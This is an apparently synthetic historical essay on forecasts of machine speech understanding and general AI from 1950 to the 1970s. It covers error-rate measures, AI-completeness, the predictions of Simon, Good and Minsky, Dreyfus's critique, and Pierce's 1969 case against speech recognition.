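# When Would Machines Understand Spoken Requests? Forecasts of Speech Understanding and of General AI, 1950 to 2026

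## What it means for a machine to understand a spoken request

Since the 1950s, researchers have made two kinds of forecast that are hard to reconcile. Some experts said that a machine that could understand spoken requests was decades or even centuries away, because nobody had solved the central problems of artificial intelligence (AI), such as giving a machine common sense and knowledge of the world. Others said that machines with general, human-level intelligence would arrive soon.

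MIT Technology Review's *communication breakdown* argues that computers will never talk properly, because they would need an explicit theory of talking, and no such theory exists or ever will. It makes the same argument about listening, because following continuous speech seems to be a skill that cannot be broken down into features and rules. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, are more optimistic about general AI and expect it within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research institute RAND.

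Whether either forecast came true depends a good deal on what counts as understanding, and a simple household request illustrates most of the difficulty of defining it.

### From sound to action

A person tells a household robot, "Leave the blue mug on the table." A microphone picks up the sound, a speech recogniser turns it into words, an interpreter works out what the words mean, and the robot chooses the action the speaker wants and carries it out. Because errors accumulate, a robot that gets each of the four steps after the microphone right 95% of the time, independently, gets only about 81% of requests right (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

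A running tap can drown out the word "blue", but even clear sound is not enough to determine which words a person spoke. A common example is "recognize speech", which sounds almost the same as "wreck a nice beach". Language Log's *Wrecking a nice beach* traces the pun to Manfred Schroeder of Bell Labs, who noticed it in the output of a vocoder, a machine that encodes and rebuilds speech, so the first listeners to mishear the phrase were human. People normally use context to tell such phrases apart. Researchers at the engineering firm BBN argued that the acoustic signal is so imprecise that even a listener who knows the vocabulary also needs knowledge of the language and the world.

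A request can be ambiguous even when every word is recognized correctly. Zukerman, Makalic and colleagues used this same request about the mug in *A Probabilistic Approach to the Interpretation of Spoken Utterances* to explain Scusi?, the interpreter they built for a robot. Its stored knowledge included three actions that "leave" could mean (leave the room, put something in a specific place, put something down), four objects that might be the blue mug, and three tables. "On" could mark where the mug should go or where it already was. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

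Scusi? keeps several candidates alive at each stage and ranks the final interpretations by probability:

Pr(I | W, C) ∝ Σ Pr(I | U, C) × Pr(U | P) × Pr(P | T) × Pr(T | W)

Here W is the sound wave, T a candidate text, P a grammatical analysis of that text, U a structure of concepts drawn from the grammar, and I an interpretation that names particular objects and actions, such as mug number 3 and table number 2. C is the context. The sum runs over the analyses that lead to the same interpretation. A later stage can overturn an earlier one. Suppose the recogniser gives "blue mutt" a probability of 0.6 and "blue mug" 0.4, and the robot has a record of a blue mug but not of a blue mutt. If the fit with the room is 0.01 for the mutt and 0.5 for the mug, the products are 0.006 and 0.2, so the robot chooses the mug.

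Spoken requests are hard to understand partly because of how people describe things. Ingrid Zukerman, in an article for 360info, notes that a red flower and a person's red hair are different colors, and that "the plant to the left of the table" may mean the speaker's left or the robot's. In "the flower on the table near the lamp", either the flower or the table could be near the lamp. Speakers can also be vague or wrong. When someone asks for the blue mug on the table, there may be two blue mugs there, or the only mug may be green.

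The machine also has to work out what the speaker wants done. Zukerman notes that any mug will do for someone who is thirsty, but not for someone who wants to show a friend a special one. A robot that hears a request to throw a chair should perhaps question it. So the robot has to estimate how sure it is of the request's meaning and how serious a mistake would be, then decide whether to ask or act.

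Execution can fail even after all of this has gone right. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) reports ten trials of a service robot whose plans came from large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to assign probabilities to sequences of words. The robot failed four times during execution, for instance because it could not identify a person or had lost track of its exact position. In another case the plan was wrong, and the robot released an object at the table instead of taking it back to the host. No trial failed because of how the robot handled objects, but ten trials is a small sample. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorts 301 failed items from household tasks and found that execution was the most troublesome stage and manipulation was the hardest part of it.

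People also change their minds mid-sentence ("the blue mug, no, the green one"), and current voice agents may start preparing an action before the speaker has finished. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. It adds that carrying out an action does not prove that it had the intended result, so the system has to check the result separately. For example, a robot may report that it has fetched a mug when the mug is on the floor.

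### Transcription, understanding and two ways to count errors

*Speech recognition* means turning spoken sound into written words, whether or not the machine grasps their meaning. *Speech understanding* means turning speech into the right response, such as a correct answer or a correctly executed command. A Bell Labs abstract, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), makes the same distinction between what it calls transcription and understanding. It also questions how sharp the distinction is, because transcription is arguably impossible without some grasp of the message. According to the abstract, most laboratories nevertheless worked on transcription alone and assumed that they could add understanding later through a simple interface. The engineer John Pierce had made a related argument against speech recognition in 1969. If that argument is right, pessimism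 about understanding also applies to dictation.

The usual measure of recognition is the *word error rate*. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the standard formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words actually spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, an insertion is an added word, and a deletion is a missing word. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Every error has the same weight, so a recogniser that turns "Patrick" into "Patricia" scores the same as one that turns it into "playing".

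The *semantic error rate* is the share of utterances to which a system gives the wrong interpretation or response, even if it got some of the words right. A longer version of the household request is "Please do not leave the blue mug on the table when you tidy up tonight", which has fifteen words. If the recogniser drops only "not", the word error rate is 1/15, or 6.7%, and the robot does the opposite of what the speaker asked. If the recogniser instead produces "Don't leave the blue mug on the table when tidying up tonight", its five errors give a rate of 33%, but the request still means the same thing.

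*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of transcripts, in which the one with the lower word error rate garbles the name of a piece of software.

| Spoken | Transcript | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please do not leave the blue mug on the table when you tidy up tonight | Please do leave the blue mug on the table when you tidy up tonight | 6.7% | reversed |
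| The same | Don't leave the blue mug on the table when tidying up tonight | 33.3% | kept |
| Try Qwen3-ASR to get the transcript (Jiang and colleagues) | Try Kunthreesir to get the transcript | 16.7% | lost |
| Um, let's maybe just open the window (Jiang and colleagues) | Let's open the window | 42.9% | kept |

Most errors in a modern transcript don't change its meaning. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that 53 to 68% of the remaining error leaves the meaning intact, depending on the subject matter. That estimate uses a numerical measure of how similar two sentences are. Such measures can miss a dropped "not", so the true share may be somewhat lower.

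Published semantic error rates measure different things. Jiang and colleagues count the utterances that fail a test in which a language model judges whether the transcript and the true wording mean the same. The model judges each pair in three rounds, with the order of the two texts swapped within each round. *Speech To Semantics* (2020), which deals with voice commands, counts errors per slot, where a slot is a piece of information such as a colour or a place. It calls the share of utterances with any such error the "interpretation error rate". If the slots in the mug request are colour, object and place, a system that gets only the colour wrong has an error rate of 33% by slot and 100% by utterance. The method of Jiang and colleagues checks only the transcript, so a system could have an error rate of zero and still pick up the wrong mug.

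### General intelligence and AI-complete problems

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers "most economically valuable work". They also list definitions based on whether a machine can pursue its own goals, automate AI research or transform the economy.

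Experts are more often surveyed about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). In the questionnaire for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), this meant that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a much easier standard, requiring only that machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues attribute the easier one to the newer survey in one passage.

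The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. The newer survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2047. The corresponding date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

A problem is called *AI-complete* if only a machine with general human-level intelligence could solve it. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives understanding and speaking a natural language "as well as a human" as an example. The term imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the rest. Nobody has proved anything similar for AI-complete problems, so the label is a judgement about how hard they are.

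A machine with general human-level intelligence could understand speech as well as people do, so machines cannot reach general human-level intelligence before they reach human-level speech understanding. If understanding speech is AI-complete, machines must reach both in the same year, and a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. In that case, someone who expects general AI in ten years contradicts someone who expects human-level speech understanding in two hundred.

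If understanding speech is not AI-complete, S can come long before G. The World Economic Forum's *When will we be able to have a conversation with a computer?* (2015) takes this view. It acknowledges that many people consider conversation "AI-Hard", another name for AI-complete. But it argues that most AI problems have turned out to be solvable without solving all of AI, so one can break conversation into parts and deal with them separately.

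Anyone who thinks speech understanding is centuries away must think general AI is at least as far off, whether or not they think the problem is AI-complete. But a machine that understands speech is evidence that general AI has arrived only if the problem is AI-complete.

The meaning of "as well as a human" also depends on what a machine is expected to understand. Zukerman and colleagues tested Scusi? on 100 utterances against a stored list of objects and actions, and a robot could do well at that without knowing much about the world. Understanding anything a person might say is a far stronger requirement, and the argument that speech understanding is AI-complete depends on it. Two forecasters who disagree can both claim to have been right if neither specifies which requirement they mean.

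### When a forecast can be scored

A forecast is scorable if it states an event, a date and a probability. "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2030 a robot will correctly carry out 95 of 100 spoken household requests from strangers" is scorable if someone also specifies the requests and who will judge the results. "Computers will soon understand us" has neither a date nor a clear event. *Speech Recognition Technology* makes a more serious claim, that reaching human performance in speech recognition requires a revolution in thinking. People can debate whether that obstacle is real, but the claim gives no year to check. Events can refute a forecast of "never" but cannot confirm it.

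The probability matters because a single outcome seldom refutes a forecast that allowed for doubt. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event doesn't happen by its date, a 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.81 and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. Likewise, if HLMI arrived in 2040, that alone would not show that a forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 was a mistake.

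The weak point in forecasts of general AI is the definition of the event. Sarma and colleagues observe that no one can cleanly settle whether AGI has been reached, so forecasting platforms use concrete tests instead. These tests are narrower than most people's idea of AGI and easier to pass, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

A dated forecast is too early if the event has not happened by the date, and too late if the event happens well before it. Everyone knows in advance when to check whether a forecast was too early. A forecast that is too late fails whenever the event happens, which could be a century before the stated date, and with speech there may be no single day when anyone would think to check.

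## Early predictions that thinking machines were near, 1950 to 1973

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Because the messages were written, it would not have to recognise speech.

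Turing also expected computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion bits (125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times that of the computer then running at Manchester. Ordinary personal computers had passed that figure by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could play the imitation game to his standard.

Over the next twenty years other researchers made bolder forecasts. The best known came from the economist Herbert Simon, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many of these forecasts in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

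| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| 1957 | Simon | Critics will accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Too vague |
| 1957 | Simon | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
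| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Unclear | Too vague |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will design better machines and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | Probably, a machine far more intelligent than any person | 2000 | Missed |
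| 1967 | Minsky | "Within a generation", AI will be "substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

### What Simon predicted

Simon made his four ten-year predictions in an after-dinner speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), presents the content as joint work with his colleague Allen Newell.

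Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the reasoning behind the predictions. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, could already solve problems that had a clear goal and a known method. Simon argued that computers were starting to use heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, to handle problems without these, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. His evidence included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs of theorems, one that designed small electric motors and one that played fairly good checkers. He also warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

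The chess prediction came true when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the speech instead of ten. Progress was slow. *ComputerChess History* notes that in the early 1980s only the best computers played at master level. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon did not say which critics, or how many, would have to approve. He reported in the same speech that one "competent judge" already found a computer's music interesting.

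In Conversable Economist's version of the psychology prediction, most theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", a condition almost any theory would meet. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quotes the fuller text in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, where the statements are about the characteristics of computer programs. On that reading the prediction failed, because most psychology in 1967 had nothing to do with programs.

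In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again. He did not explain how he judged their success, but presumably he cared more about the direction of events than about the dates.

Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers often quote this prediction without the sentences around it, which are about comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, it makes economic sense to leave people the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002),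 in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that Simon's essay, which tried to picture the economy of 1985, has held up remarkably well.

Simon's forecast about jobs holds up when read in context, but the sentence itself was still wrong, because in 1980 no machine could do most of what people did at work, at any price. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had in mind anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That may be right, but the passage does not settle it, because people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that are better than they are at everything.

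### Good, Minsky and the article in Life

Good gave ranges and conditions, so readers can trace how his view changed. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone built the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved from 1978 to about 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. In 1965 he said only that the machine was "more probable than not" by the end of the century, so its failure to appear by then is only weak evidence against his forecast.

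Minsky was less exact. In 1961 he said only that machines "may" surpass us, and he lived until 2016, so the prediction had decades to come true. His 1967 forecast is a fairer one to judge him by. He wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm within a generation, and by any usual length of a generation he was wrong.

A third prediction attributed to Minsky is much more famous, but he probably did not make it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and would reach genius level within months.

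Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or taken badly out of context. Raphael added that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but the team was changing computers and had never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspells Shakey's name and calls Turing "Ronald". It also describes the robot as capable of roaming the moon for months, though according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

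This does not show that Minsky was a cautious forecaster. In the 1990s, he recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that success would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years, a claim as suspect as the rest of his article.

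### Why capable people expected it so soon

The researchers who planned the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, usually treated as the start of AI research, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months. Their proposal, which Dr. Dobb's reprints, starts from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and it lists using language among the problems to work on. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal wildly inaccurate but judge that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. McCarthy, one of the organisers, said fifty years later that AI was harder than they had thought.

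The first results came quickly. By 1957 the Logic Theorist, written by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's checkers program later beat a former champion of Connecticut. People find both tasks difficult, and few observers had reason to think that a program could do them and still be very far from intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, recalls in the "Allen Newell" chapter of *This Could Be Important* that the early programs seemed to confirm what people had believed since Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence.

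In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), the computer scientist Monty Newborn recalls that Turing, Simon, McCarthy and others wanted a hard problem for studying how intelligent a computer could be, and "backed into chess". Many of them came to believe that whoever found the essence of great chess would have found the core of human thought. McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum later objected that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly.

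Hardly anyone saw how difficult it would be to program the things people do without effort. People recognise a face or follow a remark without noticing any work, so there seemed to be little to program. Early researchers also expected to learn how human thinking works within a few years. Good was a partial exception. He argued in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. He seems to have been right about where the difficulty lay, but he still expected a thinking machine by 1978.

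People also had less reason then to distrust a confident expert. Muehlhauser notes that governments were spending generously on long-range forecasting in the 1950s and 1960s, and that most of the research showing how badly experts forecast came later. The people building the programs soon ran into trouble. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), after the first burst of programs Newell turned to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind.

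### How divided the field was

Most early papers on AI did not mention when general intelligence might arrive, so the famous predictions come from only a few people. Other forecasters were far more guarded. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military value before 1980. He reckoned that this left perhaps 15 years in which people and computers would think best together, though the 15 might be "10 or 500".

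Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop but did not share Simon's optimism. He suggested in 1961 that translating languages and recognising patterns might require a different type of computer, whose parts would have no simple individual functions and which would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He suspected that such a machine would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. John Pierce of Bell Labs, later the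 best-known critic of speech recognition, asked how long he would have to wait.

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Their answers, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), give a rough idea of how common each view was.

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
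|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.) Only about a quarter of these specialists expected human-level machines by 1992, and the largest group did not expect them before 2022. The optimists were wrong, and the middle group probably was too, because researchers in a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, still put HLMI decades away. However, HLMI is a stricter standard than adult human intelligence.

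The poll Michie reported is a limited source. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his article gives few details of the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll at all. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Even so, the poll is better evidence of what the field believed than a few quotations from its most enthusiastic members. It came after fifteen years in which some of the early hopes had faded, so the share of optimists may well have been higher in 1960. Many respondents also called the risk of machines taking over negligible, many called it substantial and far fewer called it overwhelming.

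### Dreyfus's case against the optimists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough attack on the early forecasts. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, and according to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a talk he gave there in 1964.

Dreyfus first checked the claims. Simon's chess prediction had two years left to run, and the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof about the angles of an isosceles triangle, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years, but Pappus had known it in about 300 AD. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation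 in ten years without getting good translations. Experts had predicted in 1957 that a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years, and in 1959 that a reliable print reader was five years away. In 1963 such devices could still handle little beyond uniform typescript. In each area Dreyfus saw early success on easy cases, followed by disappointment, and he compared the claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

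Dreyfus's explanation was that something in the overall look of a chessboard draws a player's attention to the right place, and only then does the player work through sequences of moves. He cited a player's spoken account of choosing a move, which begins when the player notices that an enemy rook has no defender. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player cannot have found that rook by examining every possibility. Programs could only work through sequences of moves. Because the number of sequences multiplies with every move ahead, they had to leave most of them out, and they had no good way to choose which.

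He named three abilities of this kind. Fringe consciousness is the background awareness that guides attention. Essence/accident discrimination means seeing which features of a problem matter. Ambiguity tolerance means using a concept only as precisely as the situation requires. A chess program that uses the concept of "danger", for example, needs a definition of it, but whether a piece is in danger depends on who has the initiative and whether a forced checkmate is possible, and those depend on which pieces are in danger. A person can stop refining the definition when it is good enough for the move at hand, but Dreyfus thought a program would either use a crude definition or get stuck in a loop.

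He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on context. In his view, digital computers could handle simple formal tasks, such as logic and checkers, and tasks that need only association, such as looking up words in a dictionary. They could handle chess and difficult mathematics to a small extent. He called everyday activity in loosely defined situations "totally intractable", and his leading example was the use of natural language. If he was right, no digital computer would understand an ordinary request, whether spoken or typed. But he allowed that computers "of an entirely different sort", more like the brain, might think.

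Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, and the longest reply came from their ally Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo from MIT. Papert considered the charges that Simon had misled the public to be completely unfounded. He complained that Dreyfus relied on old papers and offered no way to measure stagnation. Papert argued that a maturing science moves from building whole demonstrations to solving technical problems, so an outsider who looks only for finished machines will think that nothing is happening. He compared its researchers to the people who work on supersonic airliners, who could not build a complete aeroplane alone. He also charged that when one method failed, Dreyfus took the problem to be unsolvable.

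Papert's best point was that the difference between chess and checkers, though vast, is one of quantity, and a bigger computer reduces it. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves in chess and about 7 in checkers, so looking six moves ahead means considering some 729 million sequences in chess and 118,000 in checkers. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade. Papert also reported that Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess and then, while his next paper was in press, lost badly at MIT to a program by Richard Greenblatt. A computing newsletter reprinted the game under Dreyfus's statement. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

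Papert was right about chess. Deep Blue won with vastly more computing power than the early programs had, and without a human player's sense of where to look. But Dreyfus had described the state of the field accurately. A year after his paper, an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled funding for machine translation. Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues find him very prescient for an outsider, and think he might have improved the field's work if he had been less antagonistic.

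Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his criticism of the methods to the digital computer itself. According to Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, neural networks had by 2024 outperformed people in games, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. A neural network consists of many simple units whose connections adjust during training. It spreads each function over many parts, rather as Shannon had imagined, and it runs as a program on ordinary digital computers. Turing had explained in 1950 that a digital computer with enough speed and memory can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so a new kind of machine may require only a new program.

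Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by arguing that when he wrote "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. Some passages do read that way, but Papert quotes Dreyfus as singling out the digital computer itself as the kind of machine that cannot behave intelligently. Dreyfus was right in 1965 to doubt Simon's dates, but his argument also implied that language would need new hardware, which proved wrong.

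### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's range

In Britain the doubts reached the people who paid for research. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, so its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) divided the field into three categories by motive and included a chapter titled "Past Disappointments". A 1973 draft review by McCarthy, held in an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory (SAILDART, 1973), explains that category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people for specific purposes. The council published the survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments from four other scientists, including Michie.

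According to one standard history, the survey was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Other historians see a milder setback. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, dates the start of the field's boom years to about 1975, though the money then went to programs with narrow commercial uses. After about 1973, few experts described human-level machines as a medium-term prospect.

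The scientist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1972, McCarthy was very uncertain about the timing. He wrote to Michie on 21 April that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made" (SAILDART, 1972).

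In 1977 McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported that he gave the same range for domestic robots. Muehlhauser found no version of the line from before 1977, and the 1972 letter contains the reasoning without the range, although people sometimes cite the line as evidence that the pioneers were never as optimistic as their reputation suggests. As a forecast, the range covers 1982 to 2477, and McCarthy did not indicate which part he thought most likely.

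## The case against speech recognition and the ARPA test of it, 1969 to 1976

The best-known case against speech recognition started from the fact that the machines of the 1960s lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already made a similar case about machine translation in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He told a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." The pen has to be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Readers work this out without noticing because they know roughly how big these things are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

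Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for readers who could already understand the text. A program that relies on neighbouring words will correctly choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where the pen is an enclosure.

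Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia and called the idea "utterly chimerical". A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make such inferences too, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. The lack of a proposal supports a claim about the foreseeable future much better than it supports the claim about every imaginable program.

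Six years later John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose findings led the American government to stop paying for machine translation. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), says that after eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer. In a test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read than the output of systems ten years newer. The demonstration had used simple or selected sentences, while the newer systems were translating a real article on space biology.

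Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day but that nobody could guess when. He had written that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on basic work with computers and linguistics, but objected to paying for practical translation systems before that work was done.

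### Pierce's argument, step by step

At least one forecast for speech recognition had already failed by 1969. J. C. R. Licklider estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. *Machine Recognition of Human Language*, a survey published in 1965, found no machine with which a person could communicate directly in natural speech or handwriting.

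Pierce set out his objections in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. The scientific part of it comes to four steps:

1. People do not hear every sound or word distinctly. They have a general sense of what a conversation is about, and they guess what the speaker said.
2. The sound therefore does not settle the words, and ordinary spoken English is not recognisable phoneme by phoneme (a phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another) or word by word.
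3. A "general phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said to it, would have to guess as well as people do.
4. Such a machine is "simply impossible" unless it has intelligence and a knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's.

Pierce quoted the psychologist William James, who had written that memory supplies much of what we think we hear. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article that borrows Pierce's title, recounts another of his examples, in which a native speaker of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train but a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot.

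Pierce was in effect claiming that even transcription is AI-complete, at least when the machine must transcribe anything anyone might say. He gave no date. The letter's abstract, reproduced in IEEE's lecture slides *Speech Recognition*, describes general-purpose speech recognition only as seeming "far away". He offered no reason to expect success soon, but he did not forecast "never" or "hundreds of years".

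The first two steps had good support. Bill Woods of BBN later described experiments in which people tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records the results. Working from the picture alone, the readers got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several possibilities. Then a computer listed the words in the vocabulary that fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers chose the ones that made sense together. They identified 96% of the words, and almost all the errors were confusions between "a" and "the". Woods also cited tape-splicing experiments in which listeners found a word much harder to recognise when it was cut out of its sentence.

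The later steps are weaker. People use a great deal of knowledge when they listen, but that does not show how much of it a machine needs. The train example supports only half of Pierce's conclusion, because the foreigner may be as intelligent as the native speaker and know as much about the world. The foreigner lacks familiarity with which words tend to go together in English, and a machine might acquire that familiarity without anything like general intelligence.

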